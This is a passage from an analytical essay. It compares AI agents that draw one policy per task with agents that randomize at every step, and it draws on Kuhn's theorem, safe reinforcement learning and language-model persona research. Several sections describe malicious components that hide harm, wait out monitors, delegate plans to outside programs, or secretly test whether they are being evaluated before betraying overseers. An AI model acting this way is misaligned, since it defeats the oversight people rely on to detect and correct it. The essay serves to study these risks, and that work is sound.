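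He used "catastrophic failure" to mean something that people could never recover from, even if it happened in the laboratory, and he hoped to find models that never fail in this way. This seemed more feasible to him than matching human intentions exactly, because a model can keep a wide margin around anything irreversible. For this to work, keeping that margin must not make the intended task much harder, and developers must be able to train models to keep it, which requires distinguishing them from models that would fail catastrophically in some case. A step mixture makes this training harder, because each of the 100 draws is another chance for the model to take the one catastrophic action.

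### Coherence, concealment and private knowledge

The table assumes that any m harmful actions are enough to cause the harm, regardless of when they occur, but many plans require harmful actions at particular steps. If a plan needs the malicious component at three particular steps, the step mixture carries it out with probability ε³, or one in a million, while the probability for the episode mixture remains 1%.

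Harmful actions may also work toward different ends. Suppose the 1% weight is split evenly among ten malicious policies, each with its own plan. A single draw still gives one of them the whole task with probability 1%. Under the step mixture, two malicious draws serve the same plan only if they select the same policy. The chance that some plan gets at least two harmful actions falls from 26.4% to 4.5%, and the chance that some plan gets at least three falls from 7.9% to 0.15%. The crossover moves from between four and five actions to between two and three.

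A plan can also depend on information that only the policy that started it has, such as which of several hundred altered records contains the false figure, or a password set for later use. A policy that stays in control can keep this information in its private working notes. In a step mixture, a later malicious draw can use it only if it is in the shared record, where the benign policy and any overseer can also read it.

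Concealment also makes the episode mixture more dangerous, although a policy that does harm at every step is easy to stop. Suppose a monitor notices half of all harmful actions and halts the task when it notices one. A malicious episode then contains two harmful actions on average instead of 100, which reduces the episode mixture's average from 1 per task to 0.02. The step mixture's average falls only to 0.79, because most of its harmful actions are the first in their task, and the monitor halts the task only after the harm is done. If malicious policies were always this crude, having a simple monitor would be a strong reason to draw once per task.

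A patient policy removes much of this advantage. The malicious component might work normally at 95 steps and do harm at five well-chosen ones, which together cause the damage. The average rate of harmful actions then falls to 0.05%, but the chance of the damage is still 1%. A step mixture with the same average rate would produce five harmful actions in about two of every billion tasks. An operator who compared only the averages would consider the two assistants equally safe.

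A malicious policy must take further actions to hide the harm it causes, and it can do so only while it has control. In the episode mixture, it keeps control after a harmful action, so it also writes the next log entry and the final report. In the step mixture, the benign policy takes the next action 99% of the time and may notice the damage and report it.

A comment under Zhu's FAQ describes a more ambitious kind of concealment. An agent might spend 99% of its thinking on doing what its overseers want and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether they are testing it, so that it can turn against them when they aren't. The 1% is a share of the agent's thinking, not the probability of drawing a policy. The strategy only works if the agent keeps the same intention from its first observation until it betrays its overseers. An agent that redrew its policy at every step would almost always abandon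 that intention at the next draw.

Redrawing the policy at every step doesn't protect against plans that continue outside the agent. If a malicious policy can start a program that keeps running by itself, or send instructions to an accomplice, it needs only one step, and drawing benign policies afterwards won't stop the plan. Frequent redrawing therefore protects much better when the agent must do everything itself than when it can delegate.

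### Many small errors and a nonlinear utility

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator knows which actions are harmful. Developers who train an agent must also express their preferences as something measurable, usually an average over single decisions. Christiano's plan combined good average performance with a separate effort to rule out catastrophic failures. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* puts worst-case guarantees first among the plan's open problems.

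One commenter doubted that the two parts could be separated. People who want an AI system to help with a task as large as preventing nuclear war can divide it into many small decisions and arrange them so that the result survives a few independent errors, for example by voting among several answers. But many decisions could still go wrong together, and the commenter thought this was more likely, because a system with a mistaken picture of the world will make related mistakes. Christiano agreed that the risk of catastrophe is present throughout the job and that he had put the point carelessly.

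A further comment in the exchange put the objection into formulas. Let π(o) be the policy's action probabilities after observation o, let p be a distribution over observations, and let f be a bounded score for taking an action after an observation. Average performance is then

$$V_{p,f}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p,\;a\sim\pi(o)}\big[f(o,a)\big].$$

Adding a penalty for catastrophes gives

$$V_{p,f,c}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p,\;a\sim\pi(o)}\big[f(o,a)\big]-\max_{o}\,c\big(o,\pi(o)\big),$$

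where c is a bounded measure of how catastrophic the policy's behaviour is after observation o. The expectation treats each decision separately, and the maximum picks out the worst single observation. The commenter saw no good reason to expect that, for any utility U people might have over whole policies, there are easy-to-find choices of p, f and c for which nearly maximizing this expression gives a policy nearly as good as one that nearly maximizes U.

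The two files from the earlier example show the difficulty with the first formula. Let x be the probability that the agent uses the name a in the first file, and y the probability that it does so in the second. The program works if the names match, so its chance of working is

$$U(x,y)=xy+(1-x)(1-y).$$

Any average over single decisions has the form α + βx + γy. For every such function, the values at (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same sum as the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the real utility, the sums are 2 and 0, so no choice of p and f can represent the value of a program that works. A penalty for catastrophes doesn't help if developers use it as intended, because neither name is catastrophic in either file.

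The comment listed other cases with the same structure. A wrong character matters a great deal in an otherwise correct program, but not at all in one that already contains a syntax error. Copies of an agent may have to meet at one place, which a matched draw would achieve, or spread out over different places, which calls for a crossed draw. Scoring whole episodes instead of single actions would only shift the problem from actions to episodes, since episodes must be short enough for an overseer to judge one at a time, and the overall result may depend on how they fit together.

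Suppose that five or more small harmful actions ruin one of the assistants' 100-step tasks and that fewer do no damage. If f subtracts one point for every harmful action and c is zero for all of them, both mixtures lose an average of 0.01 points per step. But the episode mixture ruins 1% of its tasks, while the step mixture ruins 0.34%. If three harmful actions were enough to ruin a task, the scores would stay equal, but the step mixture would ruin nearly eight times as many tasks as the episode mixture.

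Christiano replied that an overseer should evaluate performance by marginal impact, the difference one decision makes given everything else the system does. He acknowledged that this can leave a system stuck. If a prize requires three correct decisions and the system currently gets none right, getting one right earns nothing, so the system has no incentive to start. His schemes leave such cases to the overseer, who can penalize a first mistake by how much it would harm the system that training is meant to produce, rather than the current one.

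When failures are correlated, each harmful action can have zero marginal impact even though the actions together ruin the task. In the earlier example, the harm takes five harmful actions. In the step mixture, any one step decides the outcome if exactly four of the other 99 are harmful, which has a probability of 1.4%, so a harmful action has some marginal impact. In the episode mixture, the other 99 steps are either all harmful or all benign. Correcting one action in a malicious episode leaves 99 harmful ones, and adding one to a benign episode gives only one, so neither change affects the outcome.

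Christiano's remedy deals with this case because the overseer would penalize the first harmful action as a step toward ruin, whatever the other actions were. That penalty would push training to reduce the malicious weight. But if the overseer penalizes every harmful action equally, the two mixtures again receive the same average penalty, and training does not favor the less dangerous one. To make training favor it, the overseer would have to look at several actions from the same task together and set the penalty by how they combine.

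He also said that excluding catastrophes was meant only to keep the weights used in training within bounds, not to make up for what an average misses. If one decision in a million matters a million times as much as the rest, training must give it an enormous weight but will hardly ever sample it. He granted that excluding catastrophes can't bound the weights in every case, and said that he was trying to prevent only alignment failures, not to find the best possible policy. He considered predictable behaviour, another item on the commenter's list, a separate problem.

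Finally, he argued that any decision-maker faces these difficulties, so they count against his plan only if some unaligned AI system would handle them better. That is a reasonable answer to his question of whether a safe system could compete. But the objection still stands for a developer who has to judge the safety of one particular system, because correlated errors don't show up in an average over single decisions, however weak rival systems are.

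Later in the discussion, Christiano wanted to rely on regret bounds, which limit how far a learner's total score can fall below that of the best model in some comparison class. A reader pointed out that a learner 1,000 mistakes under the limit could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without breaking the guarantee. Christiano agreed, but replied that asking 1,001 times would then guarantee a good answer, and would probably still take a tiny fraction of the training time. This reply works for the task they were discussing, a search for inputs on which another model fails, because a wrong answer there only wastes time, but it wouldn't help if the 1,000 mistakes were actions in the world.

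### Guaranteeing the expected reward of each episode

Li and colleagues faced a milder version of the same problem, with no adversary, in which a guarantee about an average still allowed bad episodes. Earlier research had required a learning agent's total expected reward, summed over all episodes so far, to stay above a threshold. An agent could meet that requirement by following a trusted baseline policy until it had enough surplus reward to offset later episodes that went badly. Li and colleagues wanted to rule this out, because a robot learning to walk should not suffer damage in any attempt. They required that, with high probability, the policy used in every episode have an expected total reward of at least γ.

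The two algorithms enforce this in different ways, but both use lower confidence bounds. The agent uses the data collected so far to estimate how the environment responds to each action. It then calculates a pessimistic value for each policy it considers, subtracting more for actions it has tried less often. It also calculates an "optimistic" policy, which assumes that untested actions will turn out well. The agent follows the optimistic policy if that policy's pessimistic value is at least γ. If even the baseline's pessimistic value is too low, the agent follows the baseline anyway to gather data.

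In the remaining cases the algorithms mix. EpsMix draws one of the two policies for the whole episode, and chooses the optimistic one with probability

$$\rho=\frac{\underline{V}_{\text{base}}-\gamma}{\underline{V}_{\text{base}}-\underline{V}_{\text{opt}}},$$

where the underlined values are the pessimistic ones. This is the rule that, with bounds of 2.4 and 1.4 and a threshold of 2.2, gave the policy with the bound of 1.4 one episode in five.

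StepMix moves from the baseline to the optimistic policy more gradually. It builds candidate policies, each following the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy afterwards. With three steps per episode, there are four candidates, from h = 3 (the baseline) to h = 0 (the optimistic policy). StepMix finds the smallest h for which the candidate's pessimistic value reaches the threshold, then mixes that candidate with the one that follows the baseline for one step fewer, using the same formula for the weight.

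Suppose the pessimistic values are 2.4, 2.3, 2.1 and 1.4 for h = 3, 2, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 2.2, the smallest acceptable h is 2. The formula gives a weight of (2.3 − 2.2)/(2.3 − 2.1), or 0.5. The agent then follows the baseline at step 1, tosses a fair coin between the two policies at step 2, and follows the optimistic policy at step 3.

Li and colleagues describe EpsMix as the less conservative of the two, because the policy it selects may have an expected reward below the threshold. StepMix has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Its two candidates differ at only one step, so tossing the coin at that step is equivalent to tossing it before the episode starts. If the coin selects the bolder candidate, the agent follows a policy with a guaranteed value of 2.1, which is also below the threshold of 2.2. The shortfall is 0.1, compared with 0.8 for EpsMix. It is smaller because StepMix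 mixes similar policies, and the timing of the toss has no effect on it.

The price of this caution is low in theory. Regret here means the expected reward that the agent loses over K episodes by not following the best policy from the start. In an environment with S states and A actions, and with constants and logarithms left out, StepMix's regret is at most

$$\sqrt{T^3SAK}+T^3S^2A+T^3SA\,\Delta\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2}+\frac{S}{\kappa}\right).$$

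Here Δ is how far the baseline falls short of the best policy, and κ is how far the baseline's value lies above the threshold. Only the first term grows with the number of episodes, and it matches the best rate possible without any constraint. The safety requirement adds a constant term, which rises steeply as the margin κ shrinks. Li and colleagues prove that EpsMix has the same performance guarantees. They also show that the agent can learn its baseline from enough recorded behaviour, and that the number of records it needs grows with the inverse square of the margin.

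The experiments ran each algorithm ten times in a small artificial environment with five states, five actions, three steps per episode, and random rewards and transitions. The baseline favoured better actions without always choosing the best. StepMix and EpsMix both stayed with the baseline at first and then converged to the best policy without violating the constraint, EpsMix slightly faster. An algorithm that explored without a constraint also found the best policy, but it fell below the threshold in early episodes. Higher thresholds delayed both StepMix and EpsMix, and better baselines helped them. When the agent instead learned its baseline from 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes, performance hardly changed.

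In a second environment, with four states and two actions, Li and colleagues compared their algorithms with two earlier methods for learning under constraints, DOPE and OptPess-LP. DOPE left the baseline sooner but lost more reward overall, and OptPess-LP never left it. These results support the claim about efficiency but are weaker evidence about safety, because the plots show expected reward averaged over ten trials, which doesn't show how badly any one episode went.

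For both algorithms, the theoretical guarantee covers only the expected total reward. In a three-step episode with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the highest possible total is 3. A policy that earned 3 in 74% of episodes and 0 in the other 26% would have an expected total of 2.22, which would satisfy a constraint with a threshold of 2.2. If a total of 0 meant that the robot had fallen down the stairs, it could fall in 26% of its attempts without violating the guarantee.

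## Does randomizing at every step help if the agent remembers its own actions?

Randomizing at every step doesn't help by itself if the agent remembers its own actions, because such an agent can choose every action at random and still behave exactly like one that drew a single policy at the start. The step mixture scatters its harmful actions because its weights don't depend on what the agent has already done.

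This follows from a game theory theorem that Harold Kuhn published in 1953. In game theory, a mixed strategy draws one deterministic policy at random at the start of the game, and a behaviour strategy randomizes at every move. In the version of the theorem given in *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013), if a player has perfect recall, every behaviour strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy, and vice versa. Two strategies are equivalent if they give every outcome the same probability, however the other players act. For an AI agent, the environment takes the place of the other players, so equivalent policies give every trajectory the same probability in every environment.

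A player has perfect recall if she never forgets what she has observed or done. The lecture slides *Game Theory 2024* (Endriss, 2024) define this formally. If two situations look the same to a player, then the situations that came before them must also have looked the same to her, and she must have taken the same actions in them. A poker player who can't see her opponents' cards still has perfect recall if she remembers her own cards and all the bets.

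Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, credits Dalkey with showing that every behaviour strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy, and Kuhn with showing the reverse for players with perfect recall. Thompson added that without perfect recall, some mixed strategy has no equivalent that randomizes move by move. Aumann, in *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games* (1964), extended the equivalence to games with infinitely many moves or a continuous range of choices. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, proved it for continuous actions without using a game tree, and again found perfect recall both sufficient and necessary.

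### Replacing one draw with a choice at every step

Suppose an episode mixture draws policy πᵢ with probability wᵢ. To reproduce it without drawing a policy at the start, an agent can ask at every step how likely each policy would be to have produced its actions so far. After history h, the Bayesian mixture policy takes action a with probability

$$P(a\mid h)=\sum_i w_i(h)\,\pi_i(a\mid h),$$

where wᵢ(h) is the current weight of policy i. The weights start at wᵢ. After each action, the agent updates them by Bayes' rule:

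$$w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i(h)\,\pi_i(a\mid h)}{\sum_j w_j(h)\,\pi_j(a\mid h)}.$$

A policy gains weight if it was more likely than the others to take the action that the agent took. New observations don't change the weights, because the environment responds to the action, not to the policy that chose it.

Two steps are enough to see why this works. The agent observes o₁, takes a₁, observes o₂ and takes a₂. It takes a₁ with probability

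$$Z=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(a_1\mid o_1).$$

The weight of policy i is then wᵢπᵢ(a₁|o₁)/Z, so the agent takes a₂ with probability

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i\,\pi_i(a_1\mid o_1)}{Z}\;\pi_i(a_2\mid o_1,a_1,o_2).$$

Multiplying the two probabilities cancels Z and leaves

$$\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(a_1\mid o_1)\,\pi_i(a_2\mid o_1,a_1,o_2),$$

which is the agent's contribution to the trajectory's probability under the episode mixture. The environment's contribution is the same for both. With more steps, the denominator at each step cancels against the probability of the action before it, so the result holds for episodes of any length.

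If all the policies are deterministic, the agent updates by ruling out those that would have acted differently. The probability of an action is the total weight of the remaining policies that choose it, divided by the total weight of the remaining policies. *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) gives this fraction as the construction behind Kuhn's half of the theorem. An agent that uses it to name a function in two files picks a name at random in the first file and repeats it in the second, as a matched draw would.

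### What happens after one harmful action

Take the opening case again, with a benign policy that does harm with probability 0.000001 at each step. The Bayesian mixture policy's first action is harmful with a probability of just over 1%, the same as for the step mixture. If it is harmful, the malicious weight becomes

$$\frac{0.01\times 1}{0.01\times 1+0.99\times 0.000001}\approx 0.9999.$$

The second action is therefore harmful with probability about 99.99%. A second harmful action raises the malicious weight to within about one part in ten billion of 1, and the agent almost certainly stays malicious to the end of the task. If the first action is acceptable, the malicious weight falls to zero, because the malicious component would never have taken it. In both cases the agent still randomizes at every step, but the later draws are so heavily weighted that the first one almost entirely determines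 whether the agent is malicious for the rest of the task.

This assistant therefore ruins as many tasks as the episode mixture and is just as far from the benign policy by every measure. The step mixture's protection against long plans also disappears, because after a harmful action the benign policy has only about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing the next action.

The weights change more slowly when the components behave more alike. Suppose the malicious component does harm at only half of its steps, chosen at random. One acceptable action reduces its weight from 1% to 0.5%, and ten in a row reduce it to about 0.001%. A harmful first action still raises the weight from 1% to 99.98%, because the benign policy almost never takes such an action.

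An agent that remembers everything could still draw with fixed weights, and its harmful actions would then be as scattered as before. But training can easily produce the Bayesian mixture policy instead. If the demonstrations come from an episode mixture and the learner can use the full record, this policy has the lowest expected log-loss, because it gives each action its true probability after each history. The learner in the earlier example ended up with the step mixture only because it had to ignore its own past actions.

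### Looking inside and interfering

Kuhn's theorem covers what an agent does when nobody interferes with it, but an overseer who does more than watch can sometimes tell the two designs apart. An episode mixture has to store the result of its draw, and an overseer who can read the program's memory could look for it. The Bayesian mixture policy stores no such result, because it computes its weights from the record and the list of components.

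The two also react differently to changes in the record, although they produce the same trajectories when left alone. Suppose an overseer catches a harmful first action, undoes it, and replaces it in the record with an acceptable one. The Bayesian mixture policy then gives its malicious component no weight, and the rest of the task is safe. An agent that has drawn and stored a malicious policy still does harm at the other 99 steps.

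### A malicious component that waits

The record doesn't help if the malicious component has so far behaved like the benign policy. Suppose it copies the benign policy's action probabilities exactly for 90 steps, then does harm in the last ten. During the first 90 steps, both components give each action the same probability, so the update leaves the malicious weight at 0.01. At step 91, the agent has about a 1% chance of doing harm. If it does, the weight rises to 0.9999 and the last nine steps are almost certain to be harmful as well.

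A monitor can't do better by reading the record more carefully, because the first 90 steps have the same distribution whichever component produced them. Even a perfect analyst who knew both components would put the chance of a malicious episode at 1%. The reward-seeking models in Cohen and colleagues' imitator keep their weight in the same way.

If the malicious component instead did harm with probability 5% at each of the first 90 steps, a record of 90 acceptable actions would reduce its weight from 1% to about 0.01%. By then, most malicious episodes would already contain a harmful action, which a monitor could notice. The waiting component keeps its full weight only because its imitation is exact, and a real policy might not imitate that well if it had to act normally while planning something else.

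In this case, an observer also cannot tell from the agent's actions when the draw was made. One program might draw a component before the first step and store the result. Another might follow the benign policy for 90 steps, then switch to the malicious component for the last ten with probability 1%. In the second program, no malicious policy is in control during the first 90 steps, so even a perfect inspection of which policy is in control at step 50 would find nothing wrong. An inspector would have to find the code that makes the later draw.

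An overseer could tell the two programs apart by rerunning the last part of the task. If the overseer saves the second program's state after step 90 and continues from there 1,000 times with fresh randomness, about ten of the continuations will be harmful. The first program has stored its draw, so either all 1,000 continuations will be harmful or almost certainly none will.

### Replacing choices at every step with one draw

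The other half of the theorem turns a policy that randomizes at every step into a single draw. Before the episode, the agent goes through every history it could meet, independently samples an action for each one using the policy's probabilities, and writes that action into a table. The table is a deterministic policy, which the agent follows for the whole episode.

With two steps and no informative observations, the possible histories are the start, an acceptable first action and a harmful first action. The table is filled in with one toss per history, so there are eight possible tables. If every toss has a 1% chance of harm, the agent takes two harmful actions in a row only when the entries for the start and for a harmful first action are both harmful. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, the same as for the step mixture. The entry for an acceptable first action doesn't matter,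 because the agent never reaches it after a harmful one.

The same argument works for longer episodes. A trajectory uses one entry per step and never repeats one, because the history gets longer with every action. Since the tosses are independent, the probability that the table produces a given sequence of actions is the product of each action's probability, just as if the agent had tossed each coin when it needed it. Tossing early takes far more tosses, since with 100 steps and two actions there are about 10³⁰ histories, and the agent uses only 100 of the entries. For the step mixture in the opening case, though, the chance of harm doesn't depend on earlier actions, so one toss per step is enough. The agent starts each task with a list of 100 results, for example harm only at steps 12 and 71.

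This means the same assistant can be described in two ways. It is a step mixture whose malicious component has a weight of 1%, so Christiano's ε is 0.01. It is also an episode mixture over an enormous number of deterministic policies, with about a 63% chance of drawing one that does some harm, so ε is about 0.63. A developer who reports a small ε therefore also has to report how often the agent draws and whether one draw depends on another.

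The combinations for the opening case are:

| When the agent tosses the coins | One harmful action makes another almost certain | Harmful actions are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | Episode mixture of the benign and malicious policies | A list of 100 separate tosses |
| During the episode | Bayesian mixture policy | Step mixture |
| Tasks with at least one harmful action | 1% | 63% |

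Within each column of the table, the agent randomizes at different times but behaves the same. Across columns, the correlation between its decisions changes, which changes the risk.

### When the agent forgets

Both halves of the theorem can fail if the agent forgets. Endriss gives an example of each failure, using games with a single player, Ann. In one game, Ann chooses left or right twice and wins if her choices match, but she forgets the first choice before making the second. As with the two files, she always wins if she draws between "left twice" and "right twice" before the game, but she wins only half the time if she tosses a coin at each turn, because she can't match a choice she has forgotten. She could also always win by going left twice, but then her play would be predictable.

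In the other game, Ann wins if she plays left and then right, but she forgets even whether she has already moved. Her two turns look identical to her, so she has only two deterministic policies, "left" and "right". Each repeats the same move, so drawing one of them at random never wins. She wins 25% of the time if she tosses a fair coin at each turn. The table of tosses fails here because both turns use the same entry.

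A policy that depends only on the current state has Ann's problem whenever a state recurs. Suppose the assistant sees the same form at all 100 steps, and its policy depends on nothing else. The only deterministic policies are "always act acceptably" and "always do harm", so a draw between them leads to either 0 or 100 harmful actions. A policy that randomizes at every step has to use the same probability of harm each time, because its input never changes. It can produce the scattered harm of the step mixture, but neither it nor the draw can reproduce the other.

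If the policy also sees the step number, drawing one policy per episode can reproduce randomizing at every step. The agent never meets the same state and step number twice, so it can make all its random choices in advance. Randomizing at every step still may not reproduce a per-episode draw, because the agent can't see whether it did harm earlier and so can't update the weights on the policies it might have drawn.

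| What the policy sees | Can choices at every step always reproduce a draw? | Can a draw always reproduce choices at every step? |
|---|---|---|
| The current state, which may recur | No | No |
| The current state and the step number | No | Yes |
| Everything observed and done so far | Yes | Yes |

Brice and colleagues can treat every random policy as a mixture of deterministic ones because their policies see the whole history.

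An agent that sees only the state and the step number can still match an episode mixture's averages. Let dᵢ(s, t) be the probability that policy i would be in state s at step t. The agent weights each policy by how likely it was to get there:

$$P_t(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i(s,t)\,\pi_i(a\mid s,t)}{\sum_i w_i\,d_i(s,t)}.$$

If the environment's response depends only on the current state and action, then at each step this policy visits every state and takes every action as often as the episode mixture does, so its expected reward is the same. It keeps more of the correlation when the state reveals more about the past. In the corridor with a reward at each end, an agent one step to the left of the start must have gone left, so it goes left again and always gets the reward. When the state reveals nothing about the past, as with the identical forms, the formula leaves the malicious weight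 at 1% and produces the step mixture.

Forgetting can also arise when several agents share the work. Thompson suggested that a "player" might be a team whose members can't agree on a strategy between games or communicate well enough during play. Endriss likewise mentions several agents who act for one person in different rounds. If separate copies of an assistant handle the steps of a task, draw their policies independently and can't see one another's actions, the group behaves like a step mixture even if each copy remembers its own work perfectly. A shared log makes Bayesian updating possible again.

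### Finite memory

Under Kuhn's theorem, an agent can remember a past of any length and draw from infinitely many deterministic policies. Real machines can do neither, so Main and Randour asked how much of the equivalence holds when memory is finite. They studied games that never end, in which a player can see its own actions. The player is a machine with a finite set of memory states. It chooses each action based on its memory state and the state of the game, then updates its memory. The machine can randomize its starting memory state, its actions and its memory updates, and Main and Randour compared every combination of the three.

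A machine that randomizes only its starting memory draws one of finitely many deterministic policies and follows it forever. Main and Randour prove that a machine that randomizes only its actions can always reproduce such a draw by keeping track of which policies are consistent with the actions so far. But a machine that randomizes only its starting memory can't always reproduce randomized actions. If a machine chooses between actions a and b with equal probability in every round, every infinite sequence of actions has probability zero. If nothing else in the game is random, a draw from finitely many deterministic policies must give at least one sequence a positive probability.

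The gap widens if the machine draws between policies that are themselves random. In one of Main and Randour's examples, the machine starts in either of two memory states with equal probability and never leaves it. In one state it tosses a fair coin between a and b at every step, and in the other it always plays b. After k plays of b in a row, the weight of the coin-tossing state is

$$\frac{1}{2^k+1},$$

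so the next action is a with half that probability. After ten plays of b, for instance, the weight is 1/1,025 and the chance of a is 1/2,050. As soon as a occurs, the weight jumps to 1. Action a thus remains possible at every step, and yet the machine has a probability of exactly 1/2 of never playing it.

A machine with finite memory that randomizes only its actions cannot keep a possible at every step and also leave a chance of never playing it. Each memory state has a fixed probability of playing a, and because there are finitely many states, there is a smallest positive probability. If a is possible at every step, its probability never falls below that value, so the machine is certain to play a eventually. The exact weight must keep shrinking forever, which takes infinitely many memory states.

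If a is a harmful action, it matters a lot whether the machine rounds this weight up or down. A machine that sets the weight to zero after ten plays of b behaves differently from the original in only one run out of 2,048. A machine that stops lowering the probability of a at 1/2,050 has an over 99% chance of doing harm within the next 10,000 steps. Rounding down introduces little error here, but it would be a poor rule for estimating whether an agent is malicious, since a component that waits before doing harm can act normally for any length of time.

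An episode with finitely many steps and possible observations has only finitely many histories to remember, so these impossibility results don't apply. But the player can still need a lot of memory. Main and Randour construct a game with n policies. Under each policy, the player presses a different button when an opponent offers it and declines all the others. The opponent can then ask the player to press the button that belongs to her policy. Every button she has declined rules out one policy, so a player who randomizes only her actions must remember which buttons she declined, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 memory states. With 20 policies, that is more than a million, whereas a player who draws one policy at the start needs only 20.

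Randomizing the memory updates avoids this problem. Main and Randour show that a machine that can randomize both its actions and its memory updates can always replace a random start with one extra memory state. The machine chooses its first action with the averaged probabilities. It then draws a memory state using the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after that action, and continues from there. For the 20 policies, 21 memory states are enough. The assistant from the opening case could likewise take its first action before drawing either component, then privately commit to one, and it would ruin tasks just as often.

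## Do language models fail as if one policy had been drawn for the whole conversation?

The evidence doesn't settle whether language models fail as if one policy had been drawn for the whole conversation. In some models, harmful text earlier in a conversation makes further harm more likely, which is the pattern a single draw would produce. But most published tests sample separate answers in fresh conversations, so they can't show whether a model's bad answers cluster in the same conversations.

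A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, including its own earlier replies, and the software running it makes a new random draw for each token. If one harmful reply makes the next almost certain, the model behaves like the Bayesian mixture policy, and therefore like an agent that drew its policy once. If earlier replies don't affect later ones, it behaves like the step mixture. A model could also do less harm after a harmful reply than before it, because it corrects that reply. The sampling procedure allows all three patterns, so only measurement can show which one a trained model follows.

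A language model carries nothing from one step to the next except the text, including any private reasoning it keeps and any files it can reread, so it can't draw a policy and store the result outside that text, as a program can. If a language model behaves exactly like the benign policy for 90 steps and then sometimes turns malicious, the draw happens after those steps, because the text contains no trace of an earlier draw.

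### A well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the mixture account a mathematical form. They write the model's distribution over text as

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where P₋ is ill-behaved, P₊ is well-behaved, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has read anything. A score between −1 and +1 rates how well a sentence behaves in some respect, such as politeness, and the model's overall behaviour is the average score of the sentences it produces. If α is 1%, P₋ always scores −1 and P₊ always scores +1, the average is 0.98.

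Such a split is always possible on paper. Wolf and colleagues suggest thinking of the parts as text from different groups of sources in the training data. Their main theorem needs two further assumptions. The average score of P₋ must be no higher than some negative number γ in every context. The two parts must also stay distinguishable: however much text P₋ has already written, its next sentence must supply, on average, more than β nats of evidence that P₋ and not P₊ is writing. Then for any small tolerance τ there is some text after which the model's average score lies below γ + τ, and that text need be no longer than

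$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\tau}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences. With β = 2 and τ = 0.1, this is about four sentences for a weight of 1% and about nine for a weight of one in a million. Making the ill-behaved part 10,000 times rarer only doubles the length.

The proof uses the weight update described earlier, except that the model's observations now also change the weights. A language model learns to predict whole documents, including the parts other people write, so a user's words are also evidence about what kind of text this is. Two users of the same model may therefore face quite different chances of harm.

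The model's own replies also count as evidence, and each good reply raises the weight of P₊. Wolf and colleagues prove, under somewhat stronger assumptions, that an adversary needs more text in a conversation than in a single message, and that the extra amount grows with the length of the model's replies. So the account predicts runs of good replies as well as runs of bad ones.

The two parts are hard to extract from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They used Meta's Llama 2 13B chat as P₊ and a copy they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable as P₋. Each sentence from the disagreeable copy supplied roughly 20 nats of evidence. As the original model read more of these sentences, its predictions moved toward the copy's, and after about three sentences it had become disagreeable. They estimated ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30 for the behaviours they tested, which would put the ill-behaved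 weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. At such weights, ordinary users would almost never encounter the behaviour by chance.

They also found that β was about five times smaller in the base model, which had no alignment training. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that less text is enough to bring it out.

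The theorem doesn't cover a component that waits before doing harm, because such a component behaves well in some contexts and is indistinguishable from P₊ while it waits. The experiments also leave open how a model fails on its own, because the model didn't write the initial bad sentences itself. They measure what it does after those sentences, not how often it would write the first one.

### Models as selecting a character

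A more recent account describes many characters instead of two parts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model first learns to imitate many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines, because predicting text requires it. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". On this account, that training mainly teaches the model which character the Assistant is.

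As formally stated, *the persona selection model* is close to a Bayesian mixture. Training on an answer gives more weight to hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted that answer and less to those that predicted something else. The result is a probability distribution over Assistant characters. Chance and the conversation so far affect which character the model simulates in a given run.

If a little weight remained on a malicious character, and its first reply revealed it, harm would cluster by conversation as in the episode mixture. Marks and colleagues don't claim this much. They say the Assistant need not be one coherent character in all contexts, and they give an example in which a model contradicts itself within a single reply. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned privately that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. A character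 fixed for the whole reply would be unlikely to do that, though Marks and colleagues think the model may have been trying to combine conflicting beliefs about the Assistant.

They are also unsure whether the characters explain everything the model does. They discuss a possible "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play and may switch partway through. A model trained to keep users engaged could try one character after another until one worked, even if none of the characters had that aim. The model might also be writing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt. The early replies would then come from a helpful character with no plan to do harm, so examining that character would give no warning of the change.

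Several experiments test whether a model bases its character on its own record in the conversation. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* put nonsensical yes-or-no questions and their answers into the conversation, then asked questions about safety. The nonsense questions were unrelated to safety and the same for every character, and only the pattern of yes and no answers differed. The models still inferred something about the character that had given the answers, and acted on it. This complicates the case of the waiting component, because a model can infer which character has been speaking from a record that looks harmless to a human reader.

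The apparent source of the earlier text also matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared harmful answers presented as behaviour to continue with the same kind of answers presented as evidence to consult. When the answers were presented as behaviour to continue, some models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, though only with some content. A model's own earlier replies are usually behaviour to continue, so one harmful reply could plausibly lead to more in the susceptible models.

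Other results show models losing their character during a conversation, which an agent that drew one policy and followed it to the end would not do. In an example from *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a model began a goal-oriented dialogue in its assigned character but had lost it by the final question. *The Assistant Axis*, which studies a direction in models' internal activity associated with being an assistant, concludes that training ties a model only loosely to its default character. Marks and colleagues cite a finding from the same line of work that some conversations, including emotional ones, can make a model drift from that default.

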